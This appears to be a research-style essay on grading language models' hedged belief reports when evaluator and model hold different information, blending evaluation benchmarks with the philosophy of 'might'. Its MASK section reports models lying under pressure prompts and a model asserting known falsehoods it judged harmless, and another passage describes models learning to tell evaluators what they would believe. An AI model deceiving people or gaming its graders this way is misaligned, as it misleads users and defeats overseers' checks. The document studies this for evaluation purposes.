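# Evaluating whether a language model's reported beliefs are correct when the evaluator has different information

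## Background: hedged reports and unequal information

Language models report beliefs about matters such as the year of a treaty or the reason a server failed. Developers and researchers grade these reports in bulk, mostly with software that compares each one to a stored answer. The comparison is easy when the model asserts something without hedging and the grader has the same information as the model. It is harder when the model hedges, and harder still when either the model or the grader has information the other lacks.

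For example, a web service goes down overnight, and in the morning an engineer pastes the crash log into a language model and asks for the cause. The log ends with a run of warnings from the cache, which stores copies of recently used data for quick access. The model reports that "the fault might be in the cache". Some days later a colleague repairs the service, and the repair record shows where the fault was. Someone then uses that record to grade whether the model's report was correct.

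Diagnosing problems from logs is an ordinary task for language models. *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of log analysis with language models, covers many systems that take in logs, sometimes with code or trouble tickets, and return a probable cause for an operator to act on.

The model's *reported belief* is what it says it believes, whether or not it holds that belief in any deeper sense. (Philosophers have no agreed theory of belief, and some object to ascribing beliefs to machines at all.) A *hedge* is a word or phrase that weakens a claim, such as "might", "probably" or "I think". The *embedded claim* is what remains without the hedge, here "the fault is in the cache". The *evaluator* is the person or system that scores the report. Each party's *evidence set* is everything it could draw on when it spoke or judged. For a model, that is its training, the prompt, any documents and the results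 of any tools it ran. Here the model had the log, while the evaluator has the repair record and may never have seen the log.

### Three standards of correctness

"Was the report correct?" combines three questions. *Accuracy* is the agreement between the reported belief and the facts, in this case whether the fault was in the cache. *Honesty* is whether the model believed what it said. *Evidential support* is how well the model's own evidence set, in this case the log, justifies the strength of its claim.

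Suppose the repair record shows that a disk was failing and that the cache warnings were a side effect. The embedded claim is then false, so the report scores poorly on accuracy. Philosophers of language disagree about whose information "might" refers to, and therefore about whether the whole sentence is false too. The report was honest if the model did consider the cache a possible cause. It was also well supported, since the log contained many cache warnings and nothing about the disk.

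All three answers would be reversed if the cache was at fault but the log showed a healthy cache and a string of disk errors, and the model named the cache only because the engineer had mentioned suspecting it. Under neutral questioning, the model ruled the cache out every time. Its report would then be accurate, but dishonest and unsupported.

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, define the difference between accuracy and honesty logically. A system is truthful if, for every statement S, its stating S implies that S is true. It is honest if its stating S implies that it believes S, and undeluded if its believing S implies that S is true. An honest and undeluded system is therefore truthful. Evans and colleagues would hold AI systems to truthfulness first, partly because nobody then has to settle what a machine believes, and partly because a system can pass an honesty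 check by coming to believe a falsehood that training rewards. Others, including Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) in *The MASK Benchmark*, have tried to measure honesty directly.

Evidential support is the standard people most easily forget. A football example in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) shows why it should be a separate standard. A referee must decide whether a player is offside and relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. This time they are wrong, and he repeats their call. Another referee has linesmen who are always right, but he has convinced himself that someone bribed them, so he ignores their report and disallows a good goal. Both referees are honest and wrong, but nobody in the first referee's position could have done better, whereas the second had the evidence he needed and misread it.

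Evans and colleagues account for this difference with the idea of a negligent falsehood. They argue that evaluators should use everything known, including facts that came to light after the statement, to decide what was true. But a statement is generally not negligent if it was reasonable given the information available at the time. The repair record is therefore good evidence of where the fault was, but no evidence of whether it was sensible to say "might be in the cache" on the morning of the crash. On their account, available information includes whatever the system could easily have looked up, so a model that had a disk-checking tool and never ran it has less of an excuse.

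Terms vary between papers. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) defines "epistemic honesty" as making claims in proportion to one's justification, and adds that a model can often be correct and still lack it. Despite the name, this definition describes evidential support. Philosophers similarly debate whether a speaker should assert only what is true, only what her evidence justifies, or only what she believes. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) compared these three rules with language models' judgments about what a fictional speaker may say, and the belief rule probably fits those judgments best. This finding concerns how models represent a speaker, so an evaluator still has to choose which standard to apply.

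Lucky guesses are common enough in real diagnosis tasks for the choice to matter. In *DataTrace*, Kwok, Lin and Luo (2026) planted faults in working data pipelines and set agents, meaning language models that can run tools, to find them. In one case a dashboard showed daily revenue of $124 million instead of $127 million because a table of exchange rates was serving the previous day's rates. Two agents correctly named that table. One had inspected the rates and the payments and followed the figures to the dashboard. The other had looked at the dashboard number and a build log, and guessed. The benchmark counts both answers as accurate but flags the guess as lucky, because the agent had covered only a third of the accepted evidence path and the benchmark requires half. Seven commercial models found the right cause 48% of the time on average, and for the average model 18% of those right answers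 lacked support. The measure is rough because it records which objects an agent opened, not whether it reasoned from them, and an agent that takes a different but valid route can lose credit.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cloud-OpsBench*, found the same gap in diagnosing cloud service faults. In roughly three cases out of ten, GPT-5 named the right cause without collecting the evidence to confirm it. They also point out the reverse problem, which is the one in the crash-log case. Scoring only the final answer does not distinguish an agent that investigated well but drew the wrong conclusion from one that never investigated.

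Combining the standards into one score does not avoid this problem. *JustDiag!* (2026), which describes a system for diagnosing faults, computes an outcome score with 40% of the weight on correctness, 25% on grounding in evidence, 25% on causal coherence and 10% on whether an operator can act on the answer. If each component is scored from 0 to 1, a correct, actionable guess with no grounding or coherence gets 0.50, and so does a wrong diagnosis that is fully grounded and coherent but not actionable. A reader could not tell these cases apart from the outcome score alone, though *JustDiag!* also scores the diagnostic process separately.

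### From prompt to score

In most automated grading, a tester writes a prompt and the model responds in ordinary prose. The prompt influences how much the model hedges. For example, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual knowledge, gives models no documents or tools and tells them to answer only if they are confident.

Next, a program has to extract checkable claims from the prose. *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a benchmark for financial agents, uses a language model to split each response into standalone claims "preserving all material qualifiers", and leaves out predictions and opinions. Both instructions affect hedged reports. Dropping the qualifier turns "the fault might be in the cache" into the much bolder "the fault is in the cache", while classifying the sentence as an opinion removes it from the test.

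The next step is to compare the model's answer with the *answer key*, the reference answer that the evaluator treats as true. The *judge model* is a second language model instructed to grade the first one's output. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, write this step as v = LLM(q, r, c), where the judge model takes the question q, the reference answer r and the candidate answer c, and returns a verdict v. In SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, the verdict is "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". An answer that contradicts the key is incorrect even if the model hedged it. If the key is the failing disk, "the fault might be in the cache" therefore gets the same mark as "the fault is certainly in the cache". The grading prompt in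 *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a later version, keeps that rule but counts a response as not attempted if it hedges between several candidates without committing to one. "The cache or possibly the disk" might therefore count as not attempted rather than incorrect.

Finally, the program combines the verdicts into a score, which in the simplest case is the percentage of correct answers. If the model also gave probabilities, the tester can check its *calibration*. A calibrated model is right on 75% of the answers it gives with 75% confidence, and likewise at every other confidence level. Wei and colleagues found that the models they tested consistently overstated their confidence. Calibration is a property of a set of claims, so a single "might" statement about one crash cannot be calibrated or miscalibrated, however the repair turns out.

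### Where the evidence sets differ

The evaluator can be better informed than the model, but that is only one of the possibilities.

| The evaluator | Crash-log example | Grading error to expect |
|---|---|---|
| knows more | It has the repair record; the model had only the log. | It marks a reasonable hedge as a mistake. |
| knows less | The model inspected the running server; the evaluator sees only the model's answer. | It accepts a plausible falsehood, or rejects a truth it cannot check. |
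| has outdated knowledge | Its key describes the software before last month's update. | It marks a current answer wrong. |
| has evidence of another kind | The model read the log; the evaluator read users' complaints. | It treats its own evidence as a check on a claim that the evidence barely touches. |

Outdated answer keys are common. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) took the questions whose answers change over time from five popular factual benchmarks and looked up the current answers. By July 2025, between 24% and 64% of the keys to those questions were out of date, depending on the benchmark. One key still listed China as the world's most populous country, so a model that answered "India" lost the point. In the worst pairing of model and benchmark, the model was marked wrong for giving the current answer on about 24% of the time-sensitive questions. These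 figures are approximate because the lookup procedure was right only about 90% of the time.

The cleanest test of an evaluator that knows less, or has the wrong sort of evidence, comes from solar-cell research. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) used 755 questions whose answers they could compute exactly from a database of 45,441 experimental devices. Judge models graded the same 4,530 responses under three conditions: with the computed key, with passages from the literature instead of the key, and with only the question and response. The researchers measured agreement with the true verdicts using Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.98 with the key, 0.58 with the passages, and 0.56 with only the question and response. The judges received at most eight passages,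 which are real evidence about solar cells but cannot confirm a median over hundreds of devices.

With the passages, the judge in that experiment estimated the systems' overall accuracy at 20.8%, close to the true 20.4%. Worryingly, the estimate was close only because the judge's errors happened to cancel: it rejected a third of the correct answers and accepted 9% of the wrong ones.

An evaluator who gives a judge model an answer key relies on two sources of information, the key and what the judge learned in training, and these can conflict. Lee and colleagues replaced the reference answers in several question sets with wrong ones and told judge models to grade against the new references. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, and it often rejected answers that matched the reference it was given. GPT-5's accuracy fell only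 from 97.6% to 95.3%, so the weakness is much smaller in some judges than in others.

### What the scores decide

People use these scores to choose between models. In the solar-cell study, Qwen3-14B, a small open model, graded six question-answering systems without the answer key. It gave the top rank to the system that answered from memory alone, which was the least accurate of the six and was right 4.2% of the time. A lab that trusted the ranking would have discarded its best system, which was right 52.6% of the time.

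Developers also train models on scores, so the grading rule affects what models learn. When Kwok and colleagues used their evidence check to select training material, the share of correct diagnoses that had support rose from 83.7% to 94.6% on held-out tasks, and accuracy rose from 29.2% to 36.7%. However, Friedl and colleagues proved that if the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a pattern that the model can learn, every sufficiently capable model ends up giving the answer that the evaluator would believe instead of its own best guess. The theorem assumes an idealised agent that performs optimally under any change to its environment, but the mechanism looks plausible for models far from that ideal. For example, a model trained on an answer key that wrongly attributes every crash of a certain type to the cache will learn to say "cache".

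The remaining use is deciding how far to believe a model. Evans and colleagues imagine bodies that certify systems as truthful before release, and others that rule on complaints afterwards. Both would need to examine a model's wording as well as how often it is right. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that a model can have perfectly calibrated confidence scores and still mislead people if it states everything as flat fact. If such a model is right 70% of the time, readers who believe everything it says will be wrong in the other 30% of cases, with no sign of which ones. The engineer with the crashed server also has only the model's sentence to go on, so whether she replaces the cache or keeps looking depends on how likely she takes "might" to mean.

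## Whose information makes a "might" claim correct

MacFarlane (2008), in *Epistemic Modals Are Assessment-Sensitive*, uses an overheard conversation to ask whose knowledge determines whether a "might" claim is true. Sally tells George, "Joe might be in Boston right now." A stranger who overhears her knows that Joe is not in Boston, because he saw him in Berkeley an hour ago. The stranger is in the same position as an evaluator with an answer key, since he has information that Sally lacks. Philosophers and linguists have argued since the early 2000s about whether speakers like Sally say something false, and their answers lead to different rules for grading a hedged report.

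### The standard analysis

Most linguists treat "might" as a word about possibilities. Start with a body of information, and let B be the set of possible worlds compatible with it, meaning all the ways things could be that the information does not exclude. Then:

"might X" is true relative to B if and only if X is true in at least one world in B.

"Must X" requires X to be true in every world in B. Von Fintel and Gillies (2008) call this analysis the canon in *CIA Leaks*. Sally has no idea where Joe is, so her B contains some worlds where he is in Boston and some where he is in Berkeley. "Joe might be in Boston" is therefore true relative to her information. The stranger's information excludes all the Boston worlds, so the sentence is false relative to his. The sentence does not mention anyone's information, and the dispute is about which B to use.

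Adding information can only shrink B, which makes "might" claims harder to satisfy. If the information contains no falsehoods, B includes the actual world. So if Joe is in Boston, "Joe might be in Boston" is true relative to anyone's knowledge. The choice of B therefore matters only when the embedded claim is false, as in the crash-log case.

### The speaker's information

Contextualists hold that the situation in which someone says "might" determines whose information counts. In the simplest version it is the speaker's own, so when Sally says "Joe might be in Boston", she means roughly "for all I know, Joe is in Boston". This explains why people readily say "he might be" when they have no idea where Joe is, and why "Joe might be in Boston, but I know he isn't" sounds contradictory.

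MacFarlane grants both points but rejects the view. If Sally had said "for all I know, Joe is in Boston", the stranger could not fault her, because she would have described her own knowledge correctly. But when she says Joe "might" be in Boston, the stranger finds it natural to call her claim false. Sally herself would probably say "scratch that, I was wrong" on hearing the news about Berkeley, and it would be odd for her to insist that her claim was true. People also argue about what might be the case, which would make little sense if each were only describing what they knew.

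Contextualists can respond by widening the group, so that "might" means "for all we know". The group then includes George, and Sally was wrong if he knew better. But MacFarlane sees no place to stop widening it. Suppose Jane has been hiding in the closet and comes out and says she just saw Joe down the hall. Sally would take back her claim in response to Jane too, although she had no idea Jane was there. She would do the same if someone who heard a recording a year later corrected her. If all these people count, Sally needed to know, before she spoke, what each of them knew, and nobody meets that standard.

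In *Norm Conflicts and Epistemic Modals*, Skovgaard-Olsen and Cantwell give an example that is a problem for both versions. A museum visitor asks two strangers, "Have you checked hall A? The Picasso might be there." He cannot be claiming that the Picasso might be there given what the strangers know, since he has just asked whether they checked. Yet they can properly answer, "No, it can't be there, we searched it", which would be a strange reply if he were only describing his own knowledge.

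Von Fintel and Gillies doubt that such replies show much. When someone says "I think it's raining", a friend who answers "No, it isn't" is denying that it's raining, not that the speaker thinks so. George may likewise be denying only that Joe is in Boston when he says that Joe can't be there. Speakers also sometimes refuse to retract a "might" claim. Alex says the keys might be in the drawer, and Billy looks, doesn't find them and asks crossly why Alex said that. Alex can fairly reply that she only said they might be there.

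In their best examples, the information that rules out a possibility arrives later. You glimpse a black face card as someone seals it in an envelope, and you say that it might be the king of spades. Ten years later the envelope is opened and the card is the jack of clubs. It would be silly to say you were wrong, even though everyone now has information that excludes the king. In another example, Sophie opens a freezer, finds no ice cream, and explains that she looked because there might have been some. Her explanation seems true although she now knows there was none. Both examples fit the view that "might" depends on what the speaker knew at the time.

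Von Fintel and Gillies later proposed a looser contextualism, in which a "might" claim has several available readings when the situation is unclear, some about what the speaker knows and some about what the group knows. The listener responds to the strongest reading on which he has a reasonable opinion. Sally can then be entitled to make the claim on one reading while George properly rejects it on another.

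### The assessor's information

Relativists hold that the relevant information belongs to whoever is judging the claim. Egan, Hawthorne and Weatherson defended this view in 2005, and MacFarlane reached similar conclusions largely independently. On this view, Sally's sentence expresses the same claim to everyone, but B is the assessor's information. The claim is therefore true when Sally assesses it and false when the stranger does, and neither of them is mistaken. Once George tells Sally about Berkeley, the claim becomes false for her too.

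This explains why people can use "might" so freely and why others can reject it so easily, which is hard to explain if the relevant information is that of a fixed group. MacFarlane later adds a rule for retraction: speakers must take back an earlier claim if it is not true as assessed from their present position. Taking it back doesn't mean admitting carelessness. In his example, all the evidence available to Sherlock Holmes points to the butler, who turns out to be innocent. Holmes's claim was inaccurate, but he was right to make it because his evidence supported it.

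Relativism requires an unusual notion of truth, in which the facts and the circumstances of speaking don't settle whether a claim is true. The envelope example is also a problem, because on this view assessors who know more should find it easier to reject the claim, however long ago someone made it. Beddor and Egan (2018), in *Might do better*, therefore propose a flexible relativism in which assessors can adopt someone else's position when it suits the question they are trying to answer. For example, the stranger will use his own information if he wants to find Joe, but Sally's if he wants to know whether she is a careful thinker.

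Cantwell has proposed a simpler alternative, objectivism, on which "might" depends on the information of someone who knew all the facts. "Might X" is then false whenever X is false, regardless of who speaks or judges. On this view, Sally said something false, but she did nothing wrong, and she should say the same kind of thing the next time she is unsure.

### Nobody's information

Expressivists, including Seth Yalcin, think it is a mistake to look for the right B. On their view, Sally's sentence expresses a state of mind that leaves open the possibility that Joe is in Boston. It doesn't describe anyone's information, somewhat as "ouch" expresses pain without reporting it. The sentence is therefore neither true nor false in the ordinary sense. Sally and the stranger still disagree, because nobody could coherently have both states of mind at once.

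Yalcin's best evidence comes from "might" claims inside longer sentences. "Suppose it is raining and it might not be raining" sounds incoherent, while "Suppose it is raining and I don't know that it is raining" is fine. If "might" described the speaker's knowledge, the two should be equally acceptable. For an expressivist, supposing something means temporarily adopting a state of mind, and no state of mind can both settle that it is raining and leave the matter open. This is a serious argument, but Phillips and Mandelkern note in *Eavesdropping* that contextualists have since developed their own accounts of such sentences.

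### What people say about these cases

Much of this argument relies on what ordinary speakers supposedly find natural, so several researchers asked ordinary speakers. Knobe and Yalcin (2014), in *Epistemic modals and context*, told online participants about Fat Tony, a mobster who fakes his own death. One expert examines the planted evidence and says that Fat Tony is dead. Another says only that he might be. Each of the 130 participants rated their agreement with one statement about one expert, from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree). Average agreement was about 5 for the statement that the "might" expert had spoken truly and about 2 for the statement that he had spoken falsely, although every participant knew that Fat Tony was alive.

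In a second experiment, with 123 people, Fat Tony heard the experts on television and said whether their claim was true or false. Participants agreed more when he called the "might" claim true (4.86) than when he called it false (3.19). When the experts said outright that he was dead, agreement was 2.03 if he called the claim true and 6.77 if he called it false. Relativists would have expected the two claims to get similar ratings.

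Knobe and Yalcin then gave 159 people a version of MacFarlane's Boston story. On average, participants rated their agreement that Sally could appropriately take back her "might" claim above 5, but their agreement that it was false only about 3. For the plain claim "Joe is in Boston", the two ratings did not differ significantly. Retraction is therefore poor evidence that a claim was false. Knobe and Yalcin suggest that Sally may be withdrawing an invitation to keep treating it as possible that Joe is in Boston, much as people withdraw questions and commands, which are neither true nor false.

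Marques (2024), in *Falsity and Retraction*, found that English and Spanish speakers tended not to think retraction was required, even where they found it appropriate. This counts against MacFarlane's rule, which requires retraction.

In *New Horizons for a Theory of Epistemic Modals*, Khoo and Phillips tested whether people think that at least one of two claims must be false. Some participants read about an inspector who has seen the evidence at the docks and says that Fat Tony could have died there, and another who has seen security footage and says that he couldn't have. Relativists predict that at least one claim must be false, while contextualists can allow both to be true. Other participants read that the police chief had said "could have" and that the inspectors disagreed about whether his statement was true. Relativists and contextualists both predict that one inspector must be wrong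 in this case. The study had 240 participants, some of whom judged claims without "could". Average agreement that at least one claim must be false was 4.38 with "could" and 5.96 without it. It did not differ significantly between the case where the inspectors made their own claims and the case where they judged the chief's. Neither standard theory fits this result. Khoo and Phillips think that people sometimes take "could" to refer to the speaker's evidence and sometimes to the best evidence available.

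Beddor and Egan found that some of the variation depends on why the question is being asked. In one story, a doctor's test shows a 75% chance that John does not have strep throat, and she tells him, "You probably don't have strep throat." A later test shows a 90% chance that he does have it. John asks a second doctor whether what the first one said is true. Some participants read that he was deciding whether to take antibiotics, and others whether he could rely on the first doctor. Of the 229 people whose answers they analysed, 73% of the antibiotics group chose "No, what she said isn't true", compared with 17% of the other group. In a "might" version of the Fat Tony story, with 120 people, the shift was smaller, from 59% to 33%.

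The strep experiment also tests whether people are only denying the embedded claim. The second doctor does not know for certain whether John has strep, and the answer options refer explicitly to what the first doctor said. Beddor and Egan conclude that denial of the embedded claim cannot explain the results, and they favour flexible relativism. But the test is not conclusive because, as Phillips and Mandelkern point out, people forced to choose between yes and no may have picked the likelier answer to whether John has strep.

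Phillips and Mandelkern's own experiments weaken the whole line of argument more. They repeated three of the earlier studies and added versions with "I think". In the Boston story, with 242 participants, people again accepted retracting Sally's claim "I think Joe is in Boston" more readily than calling it false. In the strep story, with 473 people, 75% of the antibiotics group rejected "I don't think you have strep", compared with 27% of the group concerned with the doctor's competence. The figures for "probably" were 83% and 29%. A third study, with 405 people, found a similar pattern for conflicting claims.

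People know that a later test can't change what a doctor thought two days earlier. If they still call "I don't think you have strep" untrue after the test, their verdicts probably don't show what "think" or "probably" means. Phillips and Mandelkern prefer the explanation that people are judging the speaker's suggestion about which possibilities to keep open. That suggestion can be reasonable given the speaker's evidence but unhelpful given the facts, so the verdict depends on what the judge cares about.

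Averages near the middle of a scale can also hide firm disagreement. Skovgaard-Olsen and Cantwell asked 540 people to judge claims before and after a better-informed eavesdropper's information came in. Participants then read three conflicting sets of answers to the same task, along with criticisms of each, and picked the one they thought was best. By this measure, 58% were relativists, who thought the "might" claim was true at first but not afterwards. Another 24% were contextualists, who thought it stayed true, and 18% were objectivists, who thought it had never been true. The task offered only these three positions, so it could not have revealed a fourth, but participants' choices matched their earlier judgments fairly well.

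These results are the best evidence for relativism, but two findings complicate them. When 438 of the participants returned a week later, the relativists among them showed no strong tendency to demand retraction, and an experiment with 207 new people also found little demand for it. Participants also treated "for all we know" almost exactly like "might", even though it explicitly refers to what the speakers knew. Perhaps some of them took "is the statement true now?" to mean "could someone properly say it now?"

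People agreed much more about justification than about truth. Across the whole sample, 91% of answers said the speaker was justified in making the "might" claim, while 71% said the claim was true when made and 21% said it was true after the new information. Human graders may therefore give fairly consistent marks for whether a hedge was reasonable but disagree widely about whether it was true.

### Grading the crash report

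A model had a log full of cache warnings and said "the fault might be in the cache", but the repair record later showed a failing disk. Each theory implies a rule for grading that claim.

| Theory | When the report is correct | Evaluator has only the log | Evaluator has the repair record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextualism (speaker) | The model's evidence set left a cache fault open when it answered. | Correct | Correct |
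| Contextualism (group) | The combined knowledge of the model and the engineer left it open. | Depends on what the engineer knew | Depends on what the engineer knew |
| Relativism | The evaluator's own evidence set leaves it open. | Correct | Incorrect |
| Objectivism | The fault was in the cache. | Cannot tell | Incorrect |
| Expressivism | No true-or-false grade applies. The evaluator can ask whether the model really left a cache fault open and whether that was reasonable. | Reasonable | Reasonable then, but no longer a possibility to pursue |

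The group version can penalise a model for information it never received, so it is a poor way to judge the model, though it may be a sensible way to judge a team. For example, if the engineer had already replaced the cache and seen the same crash again, but left this out of her prompt, the model's report would be false under this version.

Under relativism, two evaluators can give the same report opposite marks and both be correct. An evaluator who starts with only the log should also change the mark when the repair record arrives. A model's accuracy could therefore fall over time because the evaluator learned more, even if the model and its answers stayed the same. Flexible relativists could avoid this by telling the evaluator to judge from the model's position, which gives the same marks as speaker-based contextualism.

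Under SimpleQA's rule for hedged answers, a model gains nothing by hedging a false claim. Relativism and objectivism have the same effect when the evaluator knows the facts.

The speaker-based reading has the opposite problem, because it makes a bare "might" very easy to get right. A model that has not seen the log and has no information about the server can correctly claim that the fault might be in the cache, the disk, the network or the power supply, and also that it might be in none of them, because its information rules out almost nothing. Reading the log can remove possibilities but never add any, so any "might" claim that is true relative to the log plus the model's background information was already true relative to the background information alone. The less information a model has, the more "might" claims it can get right, and a model that hedged every answer this way could score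 close to 100% while giving the engineer no useful information.

In conversation, people expect a "might" claim to be more than just compatible with what the speaker knows. Von Fintel and Gillies observe that someone who says "might" picks out a possibility that listeners should not ignore, and often has some positive evidence for it. Some linguists put part of this into the meaning of "might" by requiring X's probability to exceed a low threshold. An evaluator who adopts the speaker-based reading should therefore also check whether the model had a reason, based on the log, to single out the cache. In this case it did, but the ignorant model would fail the check.

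### What an evaluator can decide without a theory

An evaluator can grade a "might" claim without settling what "might" means. Contextualists, relativists and expressivists can all agree that a cache fault was possible given the log and that the repair record rules one out. They disagree about how these facts affect whether the report was "true". The evaluator can leave that word out of the rubric and ask, "Given only the log, was a cache fault still possible?" or "Given the repair record, was the fault in the cache?" Both questions have clear answers, and the evaluator can score each one separately.

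If a rubric asks only "Is the report true?", the grader has to choose whose information to judge it against. In the strep experiment, changing the patient's reason for asking raised the share of "not true" answers from 17% to 73%. Those readers were human, and judge models may respond differently, but neither has to guess the purpose of the evaluation if the rubric states it.

The wording should also specify which information is meant. Skovgaard-Olsen and Cantwell's participants often ignored the difference between "might" and "for all we know". Adding "As of Monday" before "for all we know" helped somewhat, though not on every measure. "Given the log the model received on the morning of the crash" is harder to misread than "given the available evidence", which could include the repair record.

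Which information to name depends on what the score is for. A developer who wants to know whether the model reads logs sensibly should name the log, and one who wants to know how often the model finds the fault should name the repair record.

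## Eliciting a belief and checking that it can be scored

Suppose the engineer pastes the same log into the same model five times, and it identifies the cache as the cause three times and the disk twice. If an evaluator grades just one of these answers, the grade will mostly reflect chance. So the evaluator first has to check that the model's answer is stable. Ren and colleagues built such a check into MASK, an honesty benchmark they released in early 2025 that developers still use.

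### The MASK procedure

Every MASK example starts with a proposition containing one blank, which takes either a yes-or-no choice or a number. One is "The US poverty rate in 2020 was {value}", where the correct value is 11.4%. For the crash, the proposition could be "The fault {was/was not} in the cache". Fixing the proposition in advance lets the evaluator convert every later answer to a value of the same variable.

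The tester then collects answers to two kinds of prompt. A pressure prompt, written by a person, puts the model in a situation where a false statement would be useful, such as drafting a grant proposal or a press statement, without openly telling it to lie. The tester also uses neutral prompts to ask about the same proposition three times without the scenario and, for yes-or-no propositions, adds two indirect questions about related details. For example, a model that says the cache was healthy should not recommend replacing it.

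The neutral answers show what the model believed under pressure only if the pressure prompt contains no new evidence. Ren and colleagues therefore avoided phrases such as "new evidence suggests", which could change the model's belief instead of pressuring it to lie. Evidence is hard to keep out of the pressure prompt in the crash-log case. When an engineer says she suspects the cache, she puts pressure on the model, but her suspicion is also evidence because she knows the server. If the neutral prompt leaves out her suspicion, the evaluator may mistake a reasonable change in belief for a lie.

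Next, a judge model reads each answer and extracts the value it gives for the blank. Ren and colleagues found that asking a judge directly whether two answers agreed was unreliable, so ordinary code compares the extracted values. S is the value from the pressured answer, B (for belief) is the value from the neutral answers, and T is the value in the answer key. The model lied if S ≠ B, and its belief was accurate if B = T. The honesty score is 1 − P(lie), where P(lie) is the share of all examples on which the model lied.

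GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet supplied the answer key, T, and a person searched the web when they disagreed. If both models made the same mistake, it will be in the key and will lower the accuracy scores of models that hold the correct belief. Such a mistake cannot affect the honesty score, which does not use T.

Ren and colleagues checked the pipeline in two ways. They labelled 150 examples by hand, and the resulting verdicts agreed with the pipeline's 86.4% of the time. They also asked GPT-4o follow-up questions that removed the pressure to lie. Its account of whether it had lied matched the pipeline's verdict in 83.6% of the cases where that verdict was clearly "honest" or "lie".

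### Results from 2025 and 2026

The benchmark has 1,500 examples, of which 1,000 are public. Ren and colleagues tested 30 models, and most of the leading ones lied on more than a third of the examples. Grok 2 lied on 63.0%, GPT-4o on 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 26.6%. Models trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs but were, if anything, less honest. Statements made under pressure also varied between runs. When the researchers ran each pressure prompt ten times, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied at least once on 42.1% of the examples.

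Newer models do much better. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of the charts in Anthropic's April 2026 system card (a developer's report on its tests of a new model), lists MASK honesty rates of 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. If these rates are also 1 − P(lie), the equivalent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 was 73.4%.

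Progress since then has been uneven. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, published in June, reports that the model lied less often than Opus 4.6 and 4.7 but more often than Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes that model as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often followed system prompts to assert something it knew to be false, when it judged that the claim would do little harm.

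Small differences between these models should be interpreted with caution. The June test used only the public examples, which newer models may have seen in training. The original pipeline also disagreed with the manual labels on about one example in seven, which is a high error rate for comparing models that are five percentage points apart. Later judge models may well be better, but the 86.4% figure applies only to the original pipeline.

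### What happens to an uncertain belief

Ren and colleagues gave the judge model strict rules, under which "all scientific evidence indicates" gives a clear value for the blank but "some people say" does not. Two kinds of example don't count as lies. If the tested model is non-committal under pressure, the example counts as evasive. If the model's answers to neutral prompts show no knowledge or contradict each other, the example counts as "no belief".

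These rules can erase a perfectly steady belief. Suppose a model always puts the probability of a cache fault at 60%. If it says "probably the cache, but I can't be sure", a strict judge may find no clear value to extract. If it is forced to choose, and says "cache" 60% of the time and "not the cache" 40% of the time, then the probability that three independent answers agree is

0.6³ + 0.4³ = 0.28.

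The evaluator would therefore record "no belief" 72% of the time. When the three answers agree, they agree on "not the cache" in 23% of cases (0.064/0.28), even though the model thinks the cache is more likely. If five answers had to match instead of three, the evaluator would record a belief only about 9% of the time. A model that was 95% sure would pass the three-answer check 86% of the time, so the check favours confident beliefs as well as stable ones. Researchers also use disagreement between repeated answers to estimate a model's confidence, so discarding the inconsistent cases loses information about the belief.

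The rule makes sense for a test of lying, because it would be unfair to accuse a model of contradicting a view it never settled on. It works poorly for hedged reports, which often express unsettled views. It can also fail on confident reports. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports a surprising number of cases where the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. If the model's neutral answers in one of these cases were hedged or inconsistent, MASK would record no belief, and the overconfident statement would not count against the model's honesty.

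A dishonest hedge would also escape, such as "might be in the cache" when the model says it only because the engineer suspects the cache. B is clear but S is not, so the example counts as evasive.

An evaluator who cares about hedges could put the probability in the blank, as in "Given this log, the probability that the fault was in the cache is {value}". Neutral answers of 58%, 60% and 63% would show a stable belief, while 10%, 60% and 95% would not. The evaluator would have to decide in advance how much variation to allow, and still need a way to compare the number with the model's ordinary wording.

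### When a consistent answer reflects a belief

Consistent answers are good evidence that a model has something stable to report, but some philosophers want more before calling it a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, doubt that behaviour alone can reveal stable beliefs in language models. Researchers can offer people bets or pay them for good forecasts to elicit their beliefs, but a model can't receive the payment, and it's unclear whether it would care about it.

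They suggest looking inside the model instead, for example with a probe. A probe is a separate program that uses the model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing a text, to estimate whether the model takes a sentence to be true. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether a probe has found something like a belief. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

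*Accuracy* requires the representation to be mostly right about matters where the model should know the truth. This rules out internal patterns that don't track truth and so can't explain why the model performs well. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead, since a model trained on misleading data could have beliefs that are reasonable but wrong. However, reasonableness is much harder to test. Accuracy alone isn't enough, because other properties, such as "most Westerners believe this", coincide with truth on any usable test set. In earlier work, they tested probes that classified common facts with over 80% accuracy. When they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy dropped to between 40% and 60%, even after some training on other negated sentences.

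*Coherence* requires beliefs to be logically consistent and to stay the same when a statement is rephrased. If the model believes the cup is to the right of the dog, it should believe the dog is to the left of the cup. This requirement rules out probes that respond to wording. Evaluators can test coherence without knowing the right answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model shouldn't be confident that it is both even and odd. Coherence doesn't show that a probe has found the model's beliefs, because many other things are coherent too, including what most Westerners believe.

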